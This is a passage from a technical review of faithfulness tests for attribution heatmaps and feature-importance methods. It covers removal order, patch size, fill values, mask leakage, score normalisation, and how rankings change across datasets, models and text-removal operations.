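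Joining all five readings with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.25 for A and 0.39 for B. A lower area is better, so A ranks first. An evaluator who removes half the image at a time has only the readings at 0, 50 and 100%, which give areas of 0.35 for A and 0.325 for B. B now ranks first, although the heatmaps, the model and the replacement value are the same. A's advantage is at 25%, where the coarser test uses a point on the straight line between the 0 and 50% readings. This gives 0.6 instead of 0.2 for A, and 0.575 instead of 0.8 for B.

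Large steps distort the curve most where it is steep, which for a good heatmap is at the start. Some scores use only this part of the curve. *Playing the network backward* (2026) removes 1,568 pixels at a time and reports the area over the first 5% and the first 20% of the curve. On a 224×224 image, each step removes 3.1% of the pixels, so the 5% score depends only on the readings for the untouched image and after the first two steps.

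Stopping early can also make the ranking of methods less consistent from image to image. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, removed single pixels from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. When the most relevant pixels were removed first and replaced with the mean colour, alpha rose from 0.29 after 20 pixels to 0.48 after 100, about a tenth of the image. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, it rose from 0.05 to 0.24. All four values are below 0.65, a common threshold for reliability.

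### Single pixels and large patches

Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reports a correlation of 0.89 between CIFAR-10 pixels that share a side. The network can therefore recover most of the information in an overwritten, isolated pixel from the pixels around it, and much of the change in output may be an adversarial effect. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compares attribution methods with randomly scattered pixels and concludes that the output falls both because information is lost and because the removed pixels are isolated.

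Large patches hide differences between heatmaps. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird by its beak. One heatmap marks exactly the beak, and another spreads the same total over the whole head. With small patches, the first heatmap scores higher. If a single patch covers the head, both heatmaps give it the same total and rank, so they get the same score. Large patches therefore help methods with coarse heatmaps, such as Grad-CAM, which computes its values on a small grid inside the network and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

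The number of pixels in a patch means little without the size of the image. Tomsett and colleagues point out that one pixel is 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, while the 9×9 regions used by Samek and colleagues cover 0.16% of an ImageNet photograph. Tomsett and colleagues chose single pixels because a larger patch requires an assumption about the size of the features in the image.

### Experiments that change the test's patch size

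*Restricting the Flow* (2020) introduces an attribution method that adds noise inside the network to find where noise harms the network's output most. The paper evaluates the method on the whole ImageNet validation set with square tiles of two sizes. The score is the area between the two removal curves, LeRF minus MoRF, so higher is better. The information bottleneck in the table is one of several versions of the method.

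| Method | ResNet-50, 8×8 tiles | ResNet-50, 14×14 tiles | VGG-16, 8×8 tiles | VGG-16, 14×14 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | **0.573** | 0.573 | **0.581** | **0.583** |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | **0.577** | 0.555 | 0.576 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.460 | 0.493 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.485 | 0.502 | 0.438 | 0.455 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.420 | 0.453 |
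| Random control | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Larger tiles hardly change the ranking. They reverse 2 of the 91 pairs among the 14 entries on the ResNet-50, and 3 of the 136 pairs among the 17 entries on VGG-16. But both reversals on the ResNet-50 involve first place. The new method leads by 0.008 with small tiles and Guided Grad-CAM leads by 0.004 with large ones, so a paper that reported only one tile size could have ranked either method first.

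The larger patches also improved the scores of fine-grained heatmaps more than those of coarse ones, contrary to what the bird example suggests. On VGG-16, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop each gained 0.033, while Grad-CAM gained 0.007. A likely reason is that summing 196 pixels instead of 64 averages out more of the noise in a gradient. Large patches can remove a sharp heatmap's advantage, but they can also reduce the noise in a heatmap, and which effect is stronger depends on the methods being compared.

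For scores based on random subsets of pixels, using patches can determine whether the methods separate at all. When *Restricting the Flow* computes Sensitivity-n as a correlation over random sets of single pixels, all the methods score within the lowest 10% of the scale. With 8×8 tiles, they spread over the lowest 30%. Thousands of scattered pixels are a fair sample of the whole image, so their summed attribution probably varies little between draws, leaving little variation to correlate with the drop in the model's output. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also replaces the random pixels of its faithfulness correlation with patches, arguing that meaningful changes rarely affect isolated pixels.

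The two tile sizes in that experiment are close together. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) tested a wider range, cutting images into 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 patches. On a 224×224 image, each patch would cover about 2,000 pixels with 25 patches and about 10 with 5,000. They combined each number of patches with five replacement values and two networks, which gives 40 settings, and measured how close each setting's ranking came to the most common one. This closeness correlated with the number of patches at 0.57 when the most relevant patches were removed first and at 0.53 when the least relevant were. The correlations for the replacement value were no higher, at 0.57 and 0.41, even though they were the best over every possible ordering of the five values. For the choice of network, they were only 0.23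 and 0.22. Over this wider range, patch size therefore mattered about as much as the replacement value.

Changing the attribution method's patch size is a different experiment from changing the test's tile size, because it produces a new heatmap. On VGG-16, with 8×8 test tiles, *Restricting the Flow* reports a score of 0.267 for occlusion with 8×8 patches and 0.402 with 14×14 patches. Changing the test's tile size moves these two scores by only 0.009 and 0.002. Similarly, *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that LIME could pass or fail the paper's faithfulness test depending on how it divided the image into regions.

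In a time series, a segment of consecutive readings is the equivalent of a patch. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) defines two versions of the test. One replaces individual time points in order of importance and takes the area under the curve. The other replaces a segment of length $L$ around the most important point with the mean, to break the correlation over time, and records a single drop. The two versions differ in both segment length and summary statistic, so a difference in their rankings could not be attributed to segment length alone. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer et al., 2025) describes earlier work that removed data in chunks and averaged over several replacement strategies, which also combines the effects of chunking and replacement strategy in one score.

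### Why the two removal orders disagree

In a linear model, removing a feature lowers the output by the same amount no matter when it is removed. For each heatmap, the area under the curve with the most relevant features removed first (MoRF) and the area with the least relevant removed first (LeRF) therefore add up to a constant, so the two orders rank all methods the same way. The orders can rank methods differently only if features interact.

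Suppose a classifier receives a picture of a boat divided into three patches: hull, sail and water. It gives "boat" a probability of 0.9 for the whole picture, and also for the hull and sail together. The probability is 0.7 for the hull and water, and 0.5 for the sail and water. The sail alone gives 0.5, the hull 0.3 and the water 0.1. Method C ranks the hull first, then the sail, then the water, and method D ranks the sail first, then the hull, then the water.

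| Method | MoRF readings | Mean (low is good) | LeRF readings | Mean (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, hull first | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0 | **0.375** | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 0.525 |
| D, sail first | 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0 | 0.425 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0 | **0.575** |

C scores better under MoRF because removing the hull from the full picture weakens the boat prediction more than removing the sail does. D scores better under LeRF because the sail alone is better evidence of a boat than the hull alone. Neither ranking is wrong, because MoRF favours features that are necessary for the prediction, while LeRF favours features that can support it on their own.

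Test settings also cause disagreements. Tomsett and colleagues compared four attribution methods on CIFAR-10, along with an edge detector as a dummy. Under MoRF (most relevant first), gradient×input ranked best when the replacement was the mean colour, and SHAP, a method based on averaged contributions, ranked best when the replacements were random colours. Under LeRF (least relevant first), the ranking was roughly reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition at the top and gradient×input last.

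They found two likely causes. The first is that an edge detector gives low values to large areas of even colour. Painting over these areas with the mean colour removes little that helps to recognise the object, so the probability stays high and the LeRF score is good. Under MoRF, painting along an edge changes its contrast but leaves the edge in place, so the same heatmap scores badly.

The second cause is the sign of the attributions. Gradient×input and SHAP give negative values to evidence against the class, and LeRF removes that evidence first. This should raise the class probability, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left almost no room for an increase. Both methods did worse than random removal under LeRF, but better than random on the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 80%. An evaluator can avoid this problem by ranking pixels by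 absolute value, as *MambaLIFT* does, but then LeRF starts with pixels whose attribution is near zero. LeRF scores from two papers can therefore be based on removing quite different pixels first.

For each method, Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the average drops under MoRF and LeRF across images. They found correlations from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP, and took the wide range as a sign that the two scores do not measure the same thing. A large drop is good under MoRF and bad under LeRF, so if these are correlations of the raw drops, the images on which SHAP scores best in one order tend to be those on which it scores worst in the other. Some images probably lose their class easily whichever pixels are removed, which improves the MoRF score and worsens the LeRF score.

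### Information in the shape of the hole

Rong and colleagues found another source of disagreement in tests that retrain the classifier, such as ROAR. For example, if the classifier must say whether an object is on the left or the right, a good heatmap marks the object, and the evaluator blacks it out. The retrained classifier can still solve the task perfectly because the blacked-out area shows which side the object was on. Accuracy therefore does not fall, and the correct heatmap gets a very poor score under MoRF.

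They describe this leak with mutual information $I$, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels were removed, and $x'$ the image after filling:

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is the class information in the filled image, which is what the test measures. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second term is the information in the shape of the mask, and the last subtracts the part of that information that the filled image hides. If every removed pixel has the same colour, the mask is plainly visible, so the last term is close to zero and the measurement includes nearly all the information in the mask's shape.

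A ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-10 masks, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy when the masks came from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients. A network trained on the complete images reached about 85%. When mask shapes leak information about the class in this way, accuracy rises in both removal orders, which worsens a method's score under MoRF and improves it under LeRF. This is consistent with the rankings for a constant fill, where the SmoothGrad version came last of four Integrated Gradients variants under MoRF and first under LeRF.

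Noisy linear imputation makes removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting those that share a side by 1/6 and those at the corners by 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the averages depend on one another, so the evaluator solves all the equations together. The evaluator also adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness. ROAD, short for "remove and debias", fills pixels this way and tests the original classifier without retraining it.

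Across eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between MoRF and LeRF rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it. On Food-101, which has larger photographs, the correlation rose from −0.26 to 0.26 with retraining but fell from 0.32 to −0.03 without it.

Mask leakage is probably only part of the explanation, even on CIFAR-10. A classifier that has not been retrained cannot have learned which hole shapes go with which class, yet its two rankings also came to agree. More natural-looking images may explain that agreement. Rong and colleagues also tried filling the holes with a generative network. It hid the mask better than linear imputation did, but the rankings from the two removal orders agreed less, with a correlation of 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. If leakage were the only cause, hiding the mask better should have increased the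 agreement. The generative network sometimes added features that the original image did not have, which may have offset the gain.

### How much can the model still recognise?

The replacement value, the patch size and the network jointly determine how quickly a prediction collapses when an evaluator removes patches at random. Blücher and colleagues describe a test by this speed, which they measure with a reference out-of-model-scope score. This is the probability that the model still assigns to the original class after random removal, averaged over all amounts removed, so it is in effect the score of the random control. A high score means that the model can still recognize the original class in what remains.

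The reference is the original class because the model's confidence can be high even when it no longer predicts that class. If the fill comes from another photograph, the model may predict that photograph's class with high confidence. Missingness bias can have the same effect by leading the model to classify an image with black patches as a crossword.

The score shows that people can't judge a fill by eye, because its effect depends on the network. When patches were filled with the mean colour, a standard ResNet50 quickly stopped predicting the original class, while a second ResNet50, trained with heavier alterations of its training images, stayed confident even when much of the picture was missing. The effect of a fill also depends on patch size. Simple fills such as mean colour did less damage in a few large patches than in many small ones. Fills that reconstruct the region from its surroundings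 worked better in small patches, because a small gap is easier to repair convincingly.

Across 40 settings tested on 100 ImageNet images, five attribution methods and a random control produced 17 different rankings when the most relevant features were removed first (MoRF) and 23 when the least relevant were removed first (LeRF). Someone promoting a particular method could therefore look for a setting that favors it. The MoRF rankings were fully consistent in settings with a high out-of-model-scope score, but where the score was low, the random control beat established methods in both removal orders.

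Part of the pattern arises because the random control's area, $R$, limits how much a heatmap can improve on random removal. On a scale where the untouched image counts as 1, the improvement is at most $R$ under MoRF, since the area can't fall below zero, and at most $1-R$ under LeRF. If random removal destroys the prediction quickly and $R$ is 0.2, the scores of useful heatmaps can span at most 0.2 under MoRF and 0.8 under LeRF. A fill that leaves the model confident raises $R$, which widens the range under MoRF and narrows it under LeRF. In the experiments, the gap between methods grew with $R$ under MoRF (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank with it under LeRF (−0.92).

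### Combining the two orders

Blücher and colleagues therefore add the improvements over random removal in both orders, and $R$ cancels out:

$$\text{SRG}=(R-\text{MoRF})+(\text{LeRF}-R)=\text{LeRF}-\text{MoRF}$$

MoRF and LeRF here stand for the areas under the two curves. The result, the symmetric relevance gain, is the area between them. With any fill, a random ranking gets zero and the highest possible value is 1. Samek and colleagues had already defined this area in a 2015 appendix, and *Restricting the Flow* uses it for the tile comparison above.

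Under the symmetric score, the 40 settings produced 7 rankings instead of 17 or 23, and those 7 differed only in the order of neighbouring low-ranked methods. The raw scores also varied less. For example, the variance across settings for layer-wise relevance propagation was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 for the MoRF improvement and 0.0128 for the LeRF improvement. The sum of the two improvements can be this steady only if one rises almost exactly as the other falls. Most of the variation in the one-sided scores therefore came from $R$ and had little to do with the heatmap.

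Picard and colleagues, who used more methods and more fills, still found that rankings under a combined score varied with the replacement value. Blücher and colleagues tested five fills on two versions of one architecture, so their 40 settings leave out many that an evaluator might choose. Samek and colleagues had also said that the area between the curves jointly measures the heatmap, the model's scoring function and how regions are removed. Subtracting the random control removes one way the fill affects the score, but a fill can still suit one heatmap better than another.

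Combining the orders can also hide a real difference between rankings. In the boat example, both rankings score exactly 0.15 because C's lead under MoRF equals D's lead under LeRF. An evaluator who reports only the symmetric score would rate them equally good and miss that removing the hull hurts the model's prediction most, while the sail alone supports it best.

Agreement between the orders also doesn't prove that a ranking is correct. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network whose weights they set by hand to count coloured pixels and name the most common colour, so they knew which pixels mattered. When the network ignored unfamiliar colours, the rank correlation between a test's ordering of attribution methods and the true ordering was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion. When they made the network respond erratically to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, the correlation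 fell to 0.47 for deletion and 0.02 for insertion. With a matching fill, insertion passes through the same images as LeRF, so the LeRF half of a symmetric score could add little except noise on a network like this one.

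## Does a ranking found on one dataset or model hold on another?

Researchers usually compare attribution methods on a few well-known image datasets. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 earlier papers, of which 12 used ImageNet and none used more than three networks. Anyone who uses these comparisons to choose a method for explaining a classifier of satellite images or loan applications has to assume that the method ranked best on ImageNet would also rank best there.

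### Twenty-six test cases

Duan and colleagues built the Meta-Rank benchmark to check this assumption. It covers eight attribution methods that work backwards through the network from its output: the plain gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), DeepLift, Deconvolution, Guided Backpropagation (a gradient that discards negative values on the way back) and Guided Grad-CAM (Guided Backpropagation combined with Grad-CAM).

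The four datasets contain satellite and aerial images (NWPU-RESISC45), dishes of food (Food-101), everyday objects (ImageNet) and scenes (Places-365). Duan and colleagues used six convolutional networks, but only some of them on each dataset. They used five on NWPU-RESISC45, three on Food-101, three on ImageNet and two on Places-365, for a total of 13 pairs of network and dataset. They tested each pair with both removal orders, MoRF and LeRF, which gives 26 test cases. In each case, they removed a growing share of the pixels, measured the network's accuracy, and ranked the methods by the area under the curve.

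Three of the networks (ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19) ran on three of the datasets, so the rankings of attribution methods can be compared with only the network or only the dataset changed. Duan and colleagues call a Spearman correlation above 0.8 strong.

| What changes | Comparisons | Strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Removal order | 9 | 0 |

The 0.8 threshold is strict. With eight methods, rho is $1-\sum d^2/84$, so swapping only the first- and fourth-place methods lowers rho to 0.79. Two rankings that miss the threshold may therefore still agree on most of the order. Some of the reversals were large, though. On VGG-19 under MoRF, Guided Backpropagation did very well on ImageNet but came third from last on Food-101. LRP came last on ImageNet with Inception-v4 but did much better with ResNet-18 and VGG-19.

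The difference between 2 and 5 does not show that the network matters more than the dataset. The comparisons overlap, and the two strong agreements between networks come from a single pair, ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on Food-101, counted once under each removal order. Changing the dataset also changes the network, because a VGG-19 trained on Food-101 has different weights from one trained on ImageNet. Without several trained copies of each network, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement would have appeared between two copies trained on the same data.

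### Checkpoints of one run, and a different fill

Rankings changed little within a single training run. Duan and colleagues saved checkpoints of a ResNet-18 after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the satellite images and ranked the methods on each. Under both removal orders, the ranking at 200 passes differed in one respect from those at 100 and 150, and slightly more from the one at 50.

But checkpoints of one run are not independent seeds, because they share the same initial weights and each continues where the previous one stopped. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, also shrinks along a cosine curve. If that curve spans all 200 passes, the rate after 150 is about 15% of its starting value, so the last two checkpoints are probably nearly the same network. The experiment shows that the exact stopping point matters little, but it cannot show the effect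 of changing the seed.

Duan and colleagues also tested whether ROAD's neighbour-based fill would make rankings agree across cases. They removed pixels in both orders, most relevant first (MoRF) and least relevant first (LeRF), for ResNet-18 on satellite images and Inception-v4 on food images. None of the correlations between these four cases was strong. The supplement to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* reports that LRP was the best method under MoRF and the worst under LeRF on the food classifier. For several methods, including Integrated Gradients, accuracy fell faster when the supposedly least relevant pixels were removed first than when the most relevant were.

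This test is small, and four of its six comparisons change both the network and the dataset. Its result on food is still consistent with the result Rong and colleagues got on Food-101 without retraining.

### Merging the rankings into one

Meta-Rank's answer to the disagreement is a single leaderboard. For each pair of methods $p$ and $q$, let $P_{pq}$ be the share of the 26 cases in which $p$ ranks above $q$. Duan and colleagues turn this share into log-odds and look for a score $\kappa$ for each method such that

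$$\kappa_p-\kappa_q=\log\frac{P_{pq}}{1-P_{pq}}$$

If one method beats another in 20 of 26 cases, its score should be higher by log(20/6), or 1.20. If each wins 13, their scores should be equal. Eight methods form 28 pairs, and each pair gives one equation. Eight scores usually cannot satisfy all 28 equations exactly, so the scores are a best fit.

| Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 2.32 |
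| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLift | 1.08 |
| Plain gradient | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

Some of these differences in rank mean little. The gap of 0.25 between the top two converts back to a win rate of 56%, so the fitted scores imply that the overall winner loses to Integrated Gradients in about 11 of the 26 cases. The methods in fourth, fifth and sixth place are about as close. A method that loses every case to a rival gets log-odds of minus infinity, so the calculation needs some cap, and how far Deconvolution falls below the rest may depend on that cap.

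The leaderboard also doesn't show where a method wins. A pair of methods contributes the same number to the fit whether one beats the other in all ten satellite cases and loses the other 16, or wins ten cases spread across all the datasets. A narrow win also counts as much as a large one. Satellite images supply 10 of the 26 cases and scenes only 4, because more networks were run on the satellite images. For someone with a food classifier, the results from the three networks tested on food are probably a better guide than the overall score, although even those results did not all agree.

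### Evidence from other benchmarks

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 attribution methods on images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (shapes stored as sets of points), with three datasets and three networks for each type of data. They found that rankings within one type "typically generalize well" across datasets and networks. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and its relatives, whose ranks varied between networks, and LRP, which needs different rules on transformers. Ranks changed a great deal between types of data. LIME's median rank over 11 faithfulness scores, for example, was 16 out of 17 on images and 6 out of 14 on point clouds.

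The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Meta-Rank compares eight fairly similar methods, case by case, on one kind of score. Klein and colleagues include methods of every kind, which probably differ more in quality, and look for trends across many scores. Larger differences in quality and more averaging both make a ranking more stable. I expect a method near the bottom on ImageNet to stay near the bottom on other photographs, but I am much less confident about which of the top methods will come first.

 

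Averaging across metrics also hides disagreements between them. In the same benchmark, one attention-based method ranked first of 17 on images under Pixel Flipping and last under sufficiency.

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and seven vision transformers of different designs, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When the methods were ranked by localisation, the rankings from different networks had an average correlation of 0.35. The study also used two faithfulness scores. One of them, Faithfulness Correlation, was close to zero for every method on every network, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57).

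The other, Faithfulness Estimate, gave Grad-CAM 0.229 on the ResNet-50 and −0.093 on a transformer called MaxViT. Eleven of the methods run on all eight networks. When they are ranked by their published averages, the correlations between the ResNet-50's ranking and those of the seven transformers range from −0.31 to 0.58, with a mean of 0.16. With eleven methods, a correlation must reach about 0.62 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the ResNet-50's ranking predicted the others poorly. Noise may account for part of this, since the differences between methods on this score were just short of significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

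*HiLRP* (2026) also reports Faithfulness Correlations near zero, on ten architectures, and attributes them to modern transformers tolerating masking so well that removing an important region barely changes the output. This cannot fully explain the low scores, because Nishankar and colleagues also got values near zero on the ResNet-50, which is not a transformer. Their evaluation settings are a likely cause. Each draw changed only 224 features of a 224×224 image, under half a percent of its pixels, and they made only 20 draws per image.

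Two studies of vision transformers outside ImageNet reached opposite results on Grad-CAM and Attention Rollout. Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributed. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, used breast MRI scans, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used WM-811K, a dataset of semiconductor wafer maps. The table gives deletion scores, so lower is better.

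| Method | Breast MRI | Wafer maps |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **0.336** | 0.492 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.413 | **0.221** |
| Random control | 0.512 | 0.480 |

Grad-CAM clearly ranks first on the scans but does no better than chance on the wafers. The networks also differ, so the reversal has no single obvious cause. Part of Grad-CAM's lead on the scans came from targeting a single class, which Attention Rollout cannot do. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all classes, using absolute gradients, its score worsened to 0.475 and it fell behind Attention Rollout. Their classifier was only 57% accurate, and they leave open whether the ranking would hold for a stronger one.

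Other rankings hold across datasets. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) compares Grad-CAM with a gradient-weighted form of Attention Rollout on images of blood cells and breast ultrasound images. Grad-CAM on a network pre-trained with DINO scored as the most faithful combination on both. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) ranks four methods in the same order on ImageNet and on a two-class version of VOC when it uses the difference between the LeRF and MoRF areas. When it uses the MoRF area alone, the top two methods swap places between the datasets.

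### Why raw scores don't compare across models

The MoRF areas in *What Helps—and What Hurts* run from 0.16 to 0.21 on ImageNet and from 0.47 to 0.71 on VOC. The higher areas on VOC could reflect its smaller number of classes rather than worse explanations. Once all the evidence is removed from an image, a classifier can still be right half the time if there are two classes, but it is almost always wrong if there are a thousand.

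Tabular data shows the same problem. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets with three kinds of model, and grouped the results by how well the models predicted. The deletion scores depended far more on the data and the model than on the attribution method. On examples that every model got right, the three methods' average scores were within about 0.04 of each other in every group, but the averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.64 across groups.

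Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, trace the problem to the highest and lowest scores that any attribution could reach. They work with AOPC, the average drop in output, and illustrate the limits with small models of four features, each present in the input:

$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4,\qquad f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

Both models output 1. For $f_1$, the best removal order starts with $x_4$ and gives drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For $f_2$, the best order gives drops of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both orders are correct, but $f_2$ scores higher because it relies mostly on one feature.

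When features interact, the worst possible attribution on one model can score higher than the best possible attribution on another. Edin and colleagues' third model outputs 0.7 if either of its first two features is present, plus 0.3 if either of the last two is. Their fourth model is the same, except that both features in a pair must be present. The best possible score on the third model is 0.60, while the worst possible score on the fourth is 0.65.

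Their remedy is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{lower}}{\text{upper}-\text{lower}}$$

(The paper's printed equation subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, but its algorithm uses the form above, which runs from 0 to 1.) Suppose an attribution method makes the same mistake on $f_1$ and $f_2$, swapping the two most important features:

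| Model | Lower limit | Upper limit | Raw score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.725 | **0.90** |
| $f_2$ | 0.35 | 0.90 | **0.775** | 0.77 |

The raw scores make the explanation of $f_2$ look more faithful. The normalised scores reverse the order, which is reasonable because confusing 0.7 with 0.2 is a worse mistake than confusing 0.4 with 0.3.

Finding the limits for real text classifiers requires a search. Trying every order is feasible only for very short texts, so Edin and colleagues also use a beam search, which builds orders one word at a time and keeps only the most promising few. Keeping five orders at each step was enough on most datasets, but news articles required 1,000. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second.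 Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared such scores across models without rescaling them.

They then used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings before and after normalisation. Comprehensiveness here removes the top-ranked words first, and sufficiency removes the bottom-ranked words first.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
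|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation reordered the models more than the methods, except for sufficiency on SNLI. For a single input and model, it shifts and scales every method's score in the same way, so it cannot change the methods' order. The small changes in their order come only from averaging over inputs with different limits.

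The scale problem therefore cannot explain the Meta-Rank reversals, because Duan and colleagues ranked the methods separately within each case. Normalisation also has the same weaknesses as the removal test. The search looks for the order that moves the output most, and on masked text that order may depend on the model's odd reactions to unfamiliar input, so a normalised score of 1 does not guarantee a correct explanation.

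### Which properties of a dataset matter?

Background is the most intuitive possible explanation for why rankings differ between datasets. An ImageNet photograph often shows one object in front of something irrelevant, while in a satellite image the evidence may fill the frame. An even background can favour some heatmaps over others, as with Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector. But Meta-Rank's datasets also differ in their number of classes, resolution and amount of training data, so its results cannot isolate the effect of background. Isolating it would require testing the same objects on different backgrounds.

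*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tests the effect of how features combine more directly. It uses generated tables with 20 columns, most of them pure noise, and trains the same kind of network on each. Katakam wrote the formulas behind the labels, so he could compare each attribution with the columns' true importance. When the formula was linear, LIME came second of five methods, with a rank correlation of 0.696. When the formula multiplied columns together, LIME came last with 0.230, while the other four methods kept their order. The drop is far larger than the spread over four seeds. It makes sense because LIME explains a model by fitting a linear one. However, true importance here is defined by the formula, and a network that is right 84% of the time may have learned something slightly different.

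Redundancy, where several features carry the same evidence, has less support outside toy models. In Edin and colleagues' third model, removing one of two interchangeable features has no effect unless the other is also removed. They suspect that the news articles needed such a wide search because some groups of words matter only together, but they did not test this.

Class balance could matter because removal tests can score attributions differently depending on the class. Baer et al. found that the same perturbation method can affect one class of time series much more than another. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) reproduces the effect in artificial series where the informative segment is known. Removal scores were often better for one class even when the attributions for the other class matched the known segment more closely.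 A dataset with more examples of the class with better removal scores would then get a better average score from equally good attributions. These results don't show whether changing the class balance can also reverse the ranking of two methods.

Lengthening an input can widen the range of possible scores. Adding four words that the model ignores to the input of $f_2$ raises the upper limit from 0.90 to 0.95 and reduces the lower limit from 0.35 to 0.175, because the best ranking puts the ignored words last and the worst puts them first. Edin and colleagues hypothesise that this is why normalisation changed their results more on short texts than on long ones, where most removals have no effect. Across Pereira and colleagues' 32 tables, the number of columns correlated weakly to moderately with Faithfulness Estimate. But wide tables differ from narrow ones in many other ways, so adding irrelevant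 columns to the same table would be a cleaner test.

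## Do scores for language models depend on how words are removed?

An evaluator who removes a pixel has to put some other value in its place. With text, the evaluator can also close the gap, hide the word from the rest of the model, or have another model rewrite the passage. Suppose an attribution method ranks "superb" first in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". The table shows six ways to remove it. (An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model.)

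| Operation | What the model receives | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The plot is thin but the acting is | The text gets shorter and may stop making sense |
| Mask token | The plot is thin but the acting is (mask) | The model may never have seen this token |
| Zero vector | The full sentence, with zeros as the embedding of "superb" | No real word has this embedding |
| Attention mask | The full sentence, but no position can read "superb" | Word positions stay the same, but the gap may be unfamiliar |
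| Infill | The plot is thin but the acting is Tuesday | The new word can add evidence of its own |
| Rewrite | The plot is thin but the acting is wooden | The text is fluent, but another model chose the new evidence |

The damage depends on how the model was trained. BERT, an older language model, was trained to fill in masked words, so its training included the mask token. Autoregressive models such as GPT-2 and Llama are trained to predict each token from the ones before it, normally without mask tokens. Deletion leaves an autoregressive model with ordinary words, but often in a sequence that nobody would write. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses the attention mask instead, because deletion shifts the positions of later words and requires splitting the text into tokens again.

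Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five operations for removing words on BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and treated the drop in accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the text had become. Accuracy fell least with the mask token and the attention mask. On film-review sentences, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than mask tokens did. When they trained BERT on texts with words already removed, the differences between operations almost disappeared.

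*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats a removal test as valid only if the model was trained on inputs with that kind of removal, so the paper masks words during pretraining. This doesn't help evaluate a model already in use, because retraining would produce a different model.

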